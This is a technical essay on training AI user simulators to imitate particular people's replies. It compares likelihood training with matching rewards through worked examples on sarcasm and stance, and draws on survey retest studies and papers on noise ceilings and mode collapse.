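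Further training can help, but the benefit depends on the examples. Ghafouri and colleagues trained on arguments for and against controversial claims, which moves opposing views apart. *When Do "More Contexts" Help with Sarcasm Recognition?* (2024) describes training that moves a sincere text away from its sarcastic translation and towards an unrelated sincere text. This suits sarcasm detection, but it would put "bad idea" closer to a sincere remark about lunch than to a sarcastic comment with the same stance.

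A language model that rates single sentences well may still relate them to each other differently from people. This matters for a matching reward, which depends on comparing two texts. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), students and several models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or how concerning each was. The models agreed with people more closely on the ratings than on which sentences resembled each other, and they agreed less on sarcasm, slang and jokes than on plain or emotional sentences. GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern. For the small Llama-3.2 model, the distances among sarcastic sentences had essentially no correlation with people's. These models are old or small by current standards, although the pattern hardly changed between Gemma models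 of 9 and 31 billion parameters.

### What people write when they drop the sarcasm

Peled and Reichart (2017), in *Sarcasm SIGN*, collected pairs of texts that in effect express the same stance, one sarcastically and one directly. They had five people rewrite each of 3,000 tweets, all tagged #sarcasm by their writers, to remove the sarcasm but keep the meaning. The ten rewriters were freelancers, half of them comedy writers and half specialists in literary paraphrase. They left a tweet unchanged when they saw no sarcasm in it, and about a quarter of the rewrites are identical to the original.

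One tweet reads "What a great way to end my night". The table gives its five rewrites and the token F1 of each against the original, leaving out the hashtag.

| Rewrite | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| "Oh what a great way to ruin my night" | 0.82 |
| "What a horrible way to end a night" | 0.75 |
| "Not a good way to end the night" | 0.63 |
| "Such a bad ending to my night" | 0.53 |
| "Well that wasn't the night I was hoping for" | 0.12 |

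All five people agreed that the night had gone badly, but their wording ranged from a single change to a completely new sentence. Another tweet called staying up till 2:30 a brilliant idea, and its rewrites include "Bad idea staying up late, not very productive" and "I need to go to bed on time". The second rewrite no longer states an opinion about last night, though it follows from one.

Peled and Reichart also trained programs to do the rewriting, and their results confirm on real tweets what the "promising start" example suggests. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many of its word sequences also appear in human rewrites. A standard translation program scored 65.2, and their own program, which replaces words like "love" and "best" with words of the opposite sentiment, scored 67.0. The difference was much larger when human judges assessed the sentiment, which was right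 in 25.7% of cases for the translation program and 46.2% for their own. The translation program had left more than half of the tweets unchanged, and these still scored well because a sarcastic tweet and its literal version often differ by only a word or two. Across all the programs, the correlation between the overlap measures and the judges' verdicts on sentiment was never above 0.18.

The examples give a fair idea of what the human rewrites lose, though nobody measured it. "Such a bad ending to my night" keeps the complaint but drops the joke. On the echoic account, the original tweet also alludes to the good evening its writer had expected. Only the rewrite with "hoping for" preserves that, and it has the least overlap. "Oh what a great way to ruin my night" keeps much of the sarcasm, perhaps because the rewriter didn't want to lose it.

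People have reasons for being sarcastic, and a literal version loses those too. Kao and Goodman cite research in which irony softens or sharpens a criticism, or marks who belongs to a group. For an AI assistant, a customer who writes "great, really helpful" after a useless answer is a harder test than one who writes "that didn't help". If the simulated customers are always blunt, developers won't find out whether the assistant can cope with sarcasm.

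So a score based on shared words can rank a reply with the opposite stance above one with the same stance, and a score based only on stance gives "bad idea" full marks even when the person being imitated would never put it that way. Scoring the manner separately helps only if the judge's scores reflect differences in manner. Wu and colleagues warn that an LLM judge scoring one description at a time may give "direct, without explanation" and "directly mock politicians with sarcasm" the same perfect score for the same comment.

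### Learning the emojis and missing the sarcasm

A made-up commenter illustrates the failure that Wu and colleagues describe. She has commented on ten news videos. Six of her comments are blunt, most with an angry emoji and four with the word "bad". The other four are sarcastic and call the policies "promising", "genius", "inspired" and "bold". The emoji and "bad" recur, so a model can learn them as habits that apply under almost any video. Each word of false praise occurs only once, so a model can't learn from word counts that her sarcasm consists of praising things she dislikes. It has to infer what she thinks of each policy and detect that she has written the opposite.

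A model that has learned only her frequent words will probably answer the next announcement with "bad idea" and an angry emoji. If she would write "well, what a promising start", the model has matched her stance but not her manner. A model that learns that she sometimes calls policies "genius", but not that she is joking, may make the reverse mistake and produce a sincere compliment.

Wu and colleagues describe something closer to the second mistake in their fine-tuned models. They report that the SFT replies copied users' tone well but were too long and often took the opposite side from the real reply. They give no counts and don't say whether sarcasm was involved, so their report is better evidence for the general worry about imitation than for the emoji example.

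Their scores for "communication", their name for manner, are more relevant to the example. On comments under BBC and CNN videos, the SFT model scored 4.2 out of 100, compared with 8.0 for the same model before fine-tuning. It also scored lower on four of the other five datasets, all except conversations with chatbots. These results would be expected if SFT taught habits rather than manner. But "communication" covers more than sarcasm and directness, and overlong replies were also likely to lose points for irrelevant additions. A more direct test would take people who were often sarcastic in their earlier comments and count how often their simulated versions are sarcastic about something new.

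## A person's reply is one draw among many

The made-up commenter who is sarcastic four times out of ten might have been blunt about the latest policy if she had written an hour later. Wu and colleagues describe users' replies as "non-deterministic by nature", and their argument against imitation depends on this claim. They support it with the pair "not a good start" and "bad idea" rather than a measurement of how often people repeat themselves.

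### Three ways a second reply could differ

If the commenter replied to the same announcement again without remembering her first reply, she might make the same objection in other words, or she might ask what the policy will cost instead. If she replied a year later, she might have come to support the policy.

A person's replies can vary because she words the same intent differently, because her intent varies even in the same context, or because she has changed. If only the wording varies, a training target that ignores wording solves the problem, as Wu and colleagues hope. If the intent varies too, that target still depends partly on chance. Changes in the person aren't noise, and a simulator should follow them. This is difficult in Wu and colleagues' setup because they build each profile by summarising a person's earliest replies and mostly test on later contexts, where someone who has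 changed her mind will contradict her profile.

One reply per context can't separate these possibilities. For that, the same person has to answer the same thing more than once.

### How often people repeat their own answers

Survey researchers routinely ask people the same questions twice. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*), Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put 88 questions to 2,058 people twice, at least two weeks apart. Most of the questions came from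 classic experiments on biased judgement or asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price. Both teams then had a language model predict each person's first answers from other things the person had told them.

| Measure | Person's own retest | Simulation of the person | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, same answer | 79.5% | 72.8% | 59.3% (most common answer) |
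| Personality, average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.65 (sample average) |
| Economic games, average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.28 (sample average) |
| Toubia and colleagues' questions, accuracy | 81.7% | 71.7% | 59.2% (random) |

On the General Social Survey, people failed to reproduce their own answer about one time in five, so the simulation's 72.8% looks much better than it would on its own. A model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' answers reached 75.2%.

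Dividing a simulator's accuracy by the person's can also make the simulator seem better than it is. Toubia and colleagues report that their simulations reach about 88% of people's consistency with themselves, but random guessing reaches 72% on the same measure. The simulations therefore close a little over half the gap between random guessing and the person's own retest.

Much of the individual inconsistency seems to cancel out across people. In one of Toubia and colleagues' experiments, 45.1% of participants refused a risky vaccine the first time and 44.8% the second. The average demand curves from the two rounds were practically identical. Noise would produce this result, but so could people changing their minds in opposite directions.

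Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *Moral Change or Noise?* to tell noise from change. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and 404 of them completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved difficult trade-offs. The context was the same each time, so people's decisions varied, not just their wording.

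The participants' ways of deciding also changed over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, and a participant's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to consider fewer factors, while others varied without an obvious pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system that allocates kidneys should follow a real change of mind and ignore tiredness. A realistic user simulator, however, should include the effects of tiredness, because real customers get tired.

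### The noise ceiling

A person's self-consistency limits how well any simulator can score, and researchers call this limit a noise ceiling. A simulator that behaves like the person can't be expected to match the person's replies better than the person would if asked again. The same ceiling is usually applied to all simulators, but one that only has to guess well may score somewhat higher.

Suppose the commenter objects to a policy with probability 0.8 and asks a question with probability 0.2. Two independent replies from her will do the same thing with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a simulator that behaves exactly as she does will match her reply 68% of the time. A simulator that always objects matches her reply more often, 80% of the time.

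More generally, if she gives answer $k$ with probability $q_k$, then

$$\sum_k q_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k q_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}$$

The left-hand side is how often she agrees with herself, and the middle is the score of the best possible guesser. With Park and colleagues' figure of 79.5%, the best guesser would score between 79.5% and 89%. This assumes the two answers are independent draws from the same distribution. The true ceiling is lower if participants remembered their first answers, and it may be higher if they changed during the two weeks.

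Correlations need a similar adjustment. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between their simulations' answers and the participants' answers. It rose to 0.74 after they corrected for inconsistency in both, so just over a quarter of the apparent shortfall from a perfect correlation was noise.

The model that best predicts responses isn't necessarily the best at simulating people. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model reduced the error on the economic games to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. A simulated customer who always takes the most likely action will never do the unlikely things that cause an assistant to make mistakes.

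All of these figures come from closed survey questions. Someone who answers a five-option question twice will often pick the same option, but two comments in her own words will almost never be identical. The ceiling for free text therefore depends on how a scorer compares the two comments. Nobody seems to have published a study in which people replied twice, in free text, to the same post.

Because a person could reply to the same post in many ways, scores for simulated comments are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues' best model averages 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with real replies. That is very poor if a person's own second reply would score 90, but rather good if it would score 20. They also ran a live study in which 111 participants each replied to a Reddit post. Asking the participants to reply again a few weeks later would have shown how well a person's second reply agrees with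 their first.

The nearest evidence on unscripted speech comes from stories. Chafe's *Things We Can Learn From Repeated Tellings of the Same Experience* compares two accounts that one speaker gave of the same experience, fifteen months apart. The events and the people in them were stable. The grammatical details varied, and so did the places where sentences ended, which Chafe thinks speakers decide as they talk. The order could also vary where chronology didn't matter. This supports the idea that content stays stable while wording varies, but the content of a comment on a policy may vary more than that of a story because it has no fixed events to recount.

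### What dialogue researchers learned from having one reference reply

Researchers who built chatbots in the 2010s had the same problem, though their goal was to judge whether a reply was appropriate. They usually scored a reply by its similarity to the single reply in their dataset. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared such scores with human judgements and found a very weak correlation for Twitter conversations and none for technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

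*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a caller tells an emergency operator about a break-in. The operator in the dataset asks when it happened. "Is anyone hurt or injured?" would be at least as good a reply, but it shares no words with the recorded one and asks about something else. Because the two replies differ in intent, a scorer that recognised every paraphrase of the recorded reply would still give the alternative a low score.

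Gupta and colleagues collected four more replies for each of 6,740 points in everyday conversations, and scored a generated reply $y$ against whichever reference in the set $R$ was closest:

$$\text{score}(y, R) = \max_{r \in R} d(y, r)$$

where $d$ is any measure of similarity. They tried eleven measures, and all of them correlated better with human ratings when there were several references. For a version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs of words, the rank correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The benefit levelled off at between four and eight references. Even with several references, no measure's correlation with human ratings reached 0.3, so the shortage of references was only part of the problem.

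The extra references also corrected a ranking that had put human replies below the best model's. With one reference, human replies scored 0.051 on this version of BLEU and the best model scored 0.066. With several, human replies scored 0.164 and the best model 0.106. Some of that improvement may be an artefact, because one crowd worker wrote all four new replies at each point and the human reply being tested came from the same set. The worker's habits could have made those replies similar, although the instructions asked for diverse ones.

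More references can't help a user simulator in quite the same way unless they come from the person being simulated. Gupta and colleagues' references are replies that somebody could appropriately give, while a user simulator has to produce what one particular person would say. If strangers supplied the extra comments on a new policy, some would praise it, and a simulator could get a perfect score for praising a policy that the real commenter hates.

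### Choosing an intent and then the words

Wang and colleagues deal with the variation by splitting it in two. In their system, UserIDA, the probability of a user's next turn $u$, given the conversation $c$ and a profile $p$, is

$$\pi(u \mid c, p) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid c, p)\, \pi(u \mid c, p, z)$$

The first factor is the probability that the user chooses intent $z$, and the second is the probability of the wording given that intent. UserIDA has six intents, all for conversations with an AI assistant.

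| Intent | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Opens a new task or topic | Asks for help planning a warm holiday |
| Amend | Changes or extends the current task | Asks to focus on Southeast Asia instead |
| Supply | Provides information or a choice | States a preference for beaches |
| Repair | Points out that the assistant got something wrong | Objects that an option is over the stated budget |
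| SetRegister | Sets the assistant's role, tone or way of responding | Tells it to act as a strict writing coach |
| GroundAccept | Accepts, thanks, closes or asks it to continue | "Great, thanks!" |

These categories are much coarser than communicative intent. Polite and furious corrections both count as Repair, so the second factor has to account for most of what makes a reply characteristic of a person.

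To train the second factor, Wang and colleagues had a language model label about 445,000 real user turns with one intent each. They then fine-tuned a simulator to write the real turn given the conversation, the profile and the label. Next, they trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding turns that resembled the real one in meaning and style and penalising turns that sounded like an AI. On its own, this reward made the simulated turns more similar to the real ones but slightly reduced intent accuracy, from 82.0% to 80.7%, because a turn can closely resemble the real one without having the requested intent.

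A fixed bonus for the right intent wouldn't reliably prevent this, since a large enough advantage in similarity can outweigh it. Wang and colleagues instead compute a penalty for each group of candidates:

$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\; q^{\text{wrong}}_{\max} - q^{\text{right}}_{\min} + 0.1\right)$$

Here $q^{\text{wrong}}_{\max}$ is the highest quality score among candidates with the wrong intent, and $q^{\text{right}}_{\min}$ is the lowest among those with the right intent. Suppose two candidates with the right intent score 0.30 and 0.20, and two with the wrong intent score 0.45 and 0.25. Then Δ is 0.35, and subtracting it from the scores of the two with the wrong intent gives 0.10 and −0.10. Both rank below every candidate with the right intent, and the order within each pair stays the same. If all four candidates have the wrong intent, there is no penalty, since subtracting the same amount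 from each score would make no difference to GRPO.

With this reward, 86.6% of the simulated turns had the requested intent. The figure was 77.3% for GPT-4o, which was given the same labels and six examples, and 62.3% for the best earlier model trained for user simulation. One language model labelled the training data, supplied the reward and scored the test, which could have inflated the result. However, human experts who labelled a sample of the simulated turns got nearly the same figure.

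Wang and colleagues also requested each of the six intents in turn at 48 points in conversations where annotators thought all six were possible. UserIDA produced at least four of the six in 91.7% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the best external baseline. That baseline was a Llama model not trained for the task, and the comparison didn't include GPT-4o, so the margin probably overstates UserIDA's lead over a good general-purpose model.

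In all these tests the simulator is told what the user will do next, so it doesn't have to do the harder task of predicting it. When a language model had to predict the next intent from the profile and the conversation so far, it agreed with the experts' labels 71.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% when it could read the turn itself. If the simulator had to rely on those predictions, only about 60% of its turns would have the right intent, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. The best earlier simulator got 56.3% without being told the intent. UserIDA is therefore very good at carrying out instructions but a much smaller advance in predicting what a given user will do. Developers can use it to test an assistant against, say, a user who keeps correcting it.

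Wang and colleagues say the gap between 71.4% and 87.9% is consistent with there being several possible next turns. A weak predictor or missing information would also produce it. They found that hiding the earlier conversation roughly doubled a language model's perplexity on turns that amended an ongoing task, and hiding the profile had nearly as large an effect on turns that opened a new one. Some of the apparent randomness therefore comes from information the model doesn't have. If a commenter is short-tempered because her train was late, her reply may be quite predictable to her husband but look random to a simulator that doesn't know about the train.

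### The state behind the reply is a single draw too

Wu and colleagues infer latent states from one real reply. If the commenter objected to the policy, training rewards the simulator for generating states that fit an objection. On another day she might have asked about the policy's cost, and training would then have rewarded different states for the same person and the same announcement. Wu and colleagues criticise exact replies as an unreliable target, but the same criticism applies to the states they infer.

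How far this applies depends on the state. Suppose she opposes the policy with probability 0.95, is sarcastic with probability 0.6, and uses her most likely exact wording with probability 0.001. Two of her replies would share a stance about 90% of the time and a manner 52% of the time, and would almost never share their wording. On these invented numbers, stance is a far more reliable target than wording, but manner is only slightly more reliable than chance. Values and long-held beliefs are probably more like stance. Emotion is likely to be less stable, and Wu and colleagues describe it as a short-term process.

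Predicting states such as stance and tone instead of wording reduces the variation in the target but doesn't eliminate it, and nobody has measured the size of the reduction. Enough examples can make up for a varying target, whether that target is a state or wording. Whether a model learns what a person tends to do depends on the training objective.

Reading the reply also adds variation. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. One expert's reading of three ancient myths is weak evidence about how a judge reads news comments. Still, a judge might find the same key points in a reply each time but describe them differently, which would change the reward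 even though the reply was the same.

Chafe's comparison suggests that the parts of a story that stay constant across two tellings are a guide to what matters to the speaker. A single telling doesn't show which parts those are, and for most commenters the only substitute for a second one is what they wrote about other things. Sarcasm in a commenter's latest reply is probably a habit if she has mocked nine ministers out of ten, but it may have more to do with the day she wrote it if she has never mocked anyone before.

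## What likelihood and matching rewards each teach

The first premise of the argument against imitation is that people rarely repeat their own wording, and the second is that their exact words are therefore a poor training target. Whether the second follows from the first depends on how training uses the words. A matching reward compares a generated reply with the real one, while SFT only makes the real one more probable.

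Suppose a commenter could reply to the same announcement many times without remembering her earlier replies, with these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability | Stance and manner |
|---|---|---|
| "well, what a promising start" | 0.2 | Against, sarcastic |
| "oh good, another winner" | 0.2 | Against, sarcastic |
| "a stroke of genius" | 0.2 | Against, sarcastic |
| "bad idea" | 0.3 | Against, blunt |
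| "good idea" | 0.1 | In favour, sincere |

She mocks the policy 60% of the time, but her most common single reply is "bad idea". The table is invented, and the numbers calculated from it below are only illustrations.

### Why matching rewards favour a single reply

The strictest matching reward gives 1 if the generated reply matches the real one word for word, and 0 otherwise. On average, a simulator that always writes "bad idea" scores 0.3, while one that behaves exactly as she does scores 3 × 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.22. Training on this reward therefore favours a simulator that is never sarcastic.

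A more lenient reward gives 1 for the same stance and manner, whatever the wording. Constant sarcasm then earns 0.6, while her own mixture earns 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. This is an improvement, because the simulator now does what she does most often, but it is never blunt and never in favour. About a hundred in a thousand people like her would support the policy, but none of a thousand such simulators would.

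A better similarity measure doesn't solve the problem. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that she writes $y$, $\pi(\hat y)$ the probability that the simulator writes $\hat y$, and $r(\hat y, y)$ the score for comparing them. The expected reward is

$$\sum_{\hat y} \pi(\hat y)\, R(\hat y), \qquad R(\hat y) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(\hat y, y)$$

This is a weighted average of the values $R(\hat y)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Always giving the reply with the highest $R$ is therefore at least as good as any mixture. The same holds with partial credit. If stance and manner are worth half a point each, constant sarcasm scores 0.75 and her own mixture scores 0.64.

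So the second premise holds for matching rewards, for the inferred states as well as the words. Wu and colleagues have their judge score several candidates together, which complicates the formula, but comparing candidates doesn't in itself reward variety. They leave diversity to future work.

By the same arithmetic, a model that guesses well can outscore a perfect simulator on a benchmark that scores matches. A low score for SFT on such a benchmark could therefore mean that it learned the wrong things about people, or it could be partly because SFT learned how much people vary.

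### Why likelihood favours the whole distribution

SFT maximises the expected log-likelihood, which splits into two terms:

$$\sum_y q(y)\log \pi(y) = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the commenter's replies. It measures how unpredictable they are and depends only on her. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the simulator's probabilities equal hers and positive otherwise. The best simulator therefore varies its replies exactly as she does. Its log-likelihood is −1.56 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

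| Simulator | Exact match | Stance and manner match | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "bad idea" | 0.30 | 0.30 | −∞ |
| Always sarcastic, three wordings equally often | 0.20 | 0.60 | −∞ |
| Same probabilities as the commenter | 0.22 | 0.46 | −1.56 |

The penalties are infinite because the first two simulators assign zero probability to replies she sometimes gives. A simulator that writes "bad idea" 96% of the time and each of the other replies 1% of the time scores −3.24, still far worse than the true distribution.

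Statisticians know this difference from weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster's pay equals the probability she gave to what happened. If she thinks rain is 60% likely, she earns the most by announcing 100%, which pays 0.6 on average. Announcing her honest forecast of 60% pays only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain that the logarithmic score is the only such rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. This makes it practical for text, where there are too many possible replies to list.

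Other proper rules show what a matching reward lacks. The Brier score of a simulator with probabilities $p_j$, when the real reply is number $i$, is

$$2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$$

The first term is twice the expected exact-match reward. The second is the probability that two of the simulator's own replies are identical. Subtracting the second from the first gives the simulator that always replies "bad idea" a score of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, compared with 0.22 for the true distribution. A developer could fix a matching reward similarly by deducting points when the simulator's replies resemble each other. GRPO already samples several replies to each prompt, so comparing them would take little extra compute.

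In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that log-probability and similarity rewards both match a single ground-truth response, when the same person could say many different things. Both methods do use one real reply per example, but the objection only applies to the similarity reward. With log-probability, the model learns the range of things a person could say, one example at a time.

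### The factor that separates the two

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Generalization of SFT* that likelihood training (SFT) makes the same update as reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward, except that it divides the reward by the model's current probability of the reply. Per unit of added probability, making reply $y$ more likely raises the expected matching reward by $q(y)$ and the expected log-likelihood by $q(y)/\pi(y)$.

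Suppose the simulator writes "bad idea" with probability 0.6 and "good idea" with probability 0.05. With the matching reward, the incentives are 0.3 and 0.1, so "bad idea" keeps gaining probability however common it already is. With likelihood, the incentives are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 0.1/0.05 = 2, so probability moves to "good idea". The likelihood incentives become equal only when the simulator's probabilities match hers.

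Wu, Zhou and colleagues consider the division a flaw because it gives great weight to replies to which the model assigns low probability. They remove it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. On a set of mathematics tests, this raised a small model's average score by 15.66 points, compared with 2.09 for ordinary SFT. The improvement is real, but part of their explanation is too strong. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the chance of sampling the reply cancels the large factor on average, so the gradient with respect to the model's output scores stays bounded.

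The benefit probably doesn't carry over to imitating people. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and a model that always gives it is ideal under either objective. But when a person's replies vary, removing the division restores the preference for a single reply. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, also found that the benefit depends on the task. Maximising each token's probability beat maximising its logarithm in mathematics, where the models gave the right tokens an average probability of about 0.8 before training. The two did about equally well in medical reasoning, where that average was about 0.5, and the logarithm did better on unfamiliar puzzles, where it was about 0.01. Naous and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.26 on real users' messages before fine-tuning, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.07. This is a different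 kind of average, but it suggests that people's messages are closer to the puzzles.

### What happens with the algorithms people use

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so it doesn't maximise the expected reward exactly. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that when rewards are simply right or wrong and groups are very large, it maximises something close to the arcsine of the square root of the probability of success. In the example, a simulator trained with an exact-match reward would then say "bad idea" about 61% of the time, which exaggerates her most common reply but keeps the others. With a reward for stance and manner, the best simulator is still always sarcastic.

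Large groups take a lot of compute, and Wu and colleagues use groups of four. At that size, Davis and Recht's formula is plain expected reward multiplied by a factor that varies by less than 7%, and the best simulator for the exact-match reward again writes only "bad idea". This is an approximation for LLM judges, because they give graded scores.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the best policy under such a penalty as

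$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. Nothing that $\pi_0$ could say becomes impossible. But suppose the starting model is already a perfect simulator of the commenter, and training continues with the reward for stance and manner. At $\tau = 1$ she becomes sarcastic 68% of the time instead of 60%, and at $\tau = 0.1$ about 97%. The penalty only limits how much worse the simulator gets. In an experiment with everyday dialogues, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, did find that rewards from a similarity judge lowered the likelihood of people's real replies.

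The three sarcastic wordings earn the same reward for stance and manner, but Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that training still changes their proportions. Each update is proportional to how often the model already gives a reply, so the wording that starts slightly ahead gains on the other two. They conclude that one outcome eventually takes over completely. That seems too strong for exact ties, because once the simulator is always sarcastic, every reply earns the same reward and the updates stop. Still, training on states can unintentionally reduce the variety of wording.

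Their remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. If the outcomes are combinations of stance and manner, their expected rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the simulator would end up with the commenter's own proportions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar method by expanding the logarithm of the success probability $p$:

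$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and the method can include more terms by sampling more replies per prompt. "Success" can mean having the same meaning as the reference answer, so in principle it could mean matching the stance and manner of the real reply. In the example, the best simulator with four samples per prompt would be sarcastic 81% of the time, blunt 19% and favourable 0%. With sixteen samples, those figures would be 62%, 31% and 7%. The method needs a judge that answers yes or no, since it doesn't yet handle graded scores.

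So a developer can train a model to predict states without training it to pick the most likely one. Choosing between words and states is separate from choosing between matching and likelihood, and HumanLM differs from SFT in both.

### Does likelihood get the meaning right too?

A simulator with the right probability for every reply must also have the right probability for every stance. Real models never get every reply's probability right, but they might still get the stances roughly right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this with factual questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled fifty answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether, for example, a meaning that made up 70% of the samples was correct about 70% of the time. This usually held for models trained only to predict text, even though their training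 doesn't explicitly involve meaning.

They explain this with a theorem, which states that a model is miscalibrated about meanings exactly when some simple correction would lower its loss. One such correction would be to scale down the probability of every wording of its most likely answer whenever it is 70% confident in that answer. Likelihood training should find these corrections if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give each kind of answer. In one model family, the model stayed fairly well calibrated after SFT but became overconfident after further training on preferences.

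These were trivia and mathematics questions rather than comments from particular people. Calibration is also a weak requirement. If 30% of comments are sarcastic on average, a simulator that predicts a 30% chance of sarcasm for every comment is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information about the individual commenter.

### How the loss divides between states and wording

Let $z$ be the stance and manner of reply $y$. In the example each reply has exactly one $z$, so the probability of a reply is the probability of its state times the probability of its wording given that state. Taking logarithms and averaging splits the simulator's error in two:

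$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q_z\,\|\,\pi_z) + \sum_z q(z)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid z)\big)$$

The entropy splits in the same way. Even a perfect simulator loses 1.56 nats. Of these, 0.90 come from not knowing which state the commenter will be in, and 0.66 (0.6 × ln 3) come from not knowing which of three equally likely sarcastic wordings she will choose.

This unavoidable loss doesn't favour one simulator over another, because it is the same for all of them. The avoidable errors are more of a problem, since likelihood counts a nat of error about wording the same as a nat of error about stance or manner. Compare two imperfect simulators:

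- One has the right states, but uses "a stroke of genius" for three quarters of its sarcastic replies. Its avoidable loss is 0.23 nats.
- The other has the right wordings within each state, but is blunt 60% of the time and sarcastic 30%. Its avoidable loss is 0.21 nats.

Likelihood ranks the second simulator higher, although it misjudges how she usually responds and the first only has a favourite joke.

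The imbalance is much greater in real text. After fine-tuning, Naous and colleagues' model had a perplexity of 3.30, or about 1.19 nats per token, so a thirty-token message has a total loss of about 36 nats. A well-calibrated guess between "for" and "against" adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is under 2% of that total. A model can therefore reduce its loss substantially by learning typical length, punctuation and favourite words while its predictions of stance hardly improve, and developers who watch only the total loss may not notice. Likelihood would eventually correct the stance too, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, but neither condition holds in practice.

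### Too few replies, and too few words that matter

Wu and colleagues' datasets contain on average about 4 comments per person for news videos, 10 for Reddit posts about personal problems and 192 for book reviews. Suppose the commenter has left four comments, each with a 60% chance of being sarcastic. There is an 18% chance that at most one is sarcastic, which would make her look like a blunt person who is rarely sarcastic. With 192 comments, the share of sarcastic ones would usually fall within seven percentage points of 60%.

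A model can learn from other people how those with similar profiles reply, so it doesn't have to learn about each person from scratch. If it can't distinguish her from people who are sarcastic 30% of the time, it maximizes likelihood by giving her a 30% chance of sarcasm. More data about other people won't correct this unless it helps the model tell her apart from them. State targets inferred from the same four comments are limited by the same lack of data about her, though they leave the model less to learn about each person.

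A person's stance may also depend on very few tokens. "Good idea" and "bad idea" differ in one word, and the rest of a longer comment often follows from an early choice. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the real tokens before it, so if the real reply begins with "bad", the model can infer the stance from that word when predicting the rest. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning doesn't change this, because the earlier tokens still come from the real replies.

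When the simulator writes its own reply, it has to choose that word itself. If it chooses wrongly, its skill at coherent writing helps it argue fluently for the wrong side. This could explain some of the SFT replies that Wu and colleagues found to have the right tone but the opposite opinion. Others may be legitimate variation, since two independent replies from the commenter in the example take opposite sides 18% of the time.

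### Habits that fail in new contexts

The fourth premise is that surface habits don't carry a person's stance and manner into new contexts. Research on robots and self-driving cars has found a general form of this problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive by copying a human from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, the model can learn to brake when the brake light is on. This rule predicts the human's behaviour very well, because the light comes on whenever the human brakes. But it is useless when the model drives, because the light stays off until the model brakes.

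De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simulated control tasks and Atari games by giving imitators the expert's previous action. In Pong, the imitators with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results in which a model given the car's past positions had a better validation perplexity than one without them (0.83 against 0.99), but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. So a low loss on held-out data from the same situations as the training data doesn't show that an imitator has learned why the expert acts.

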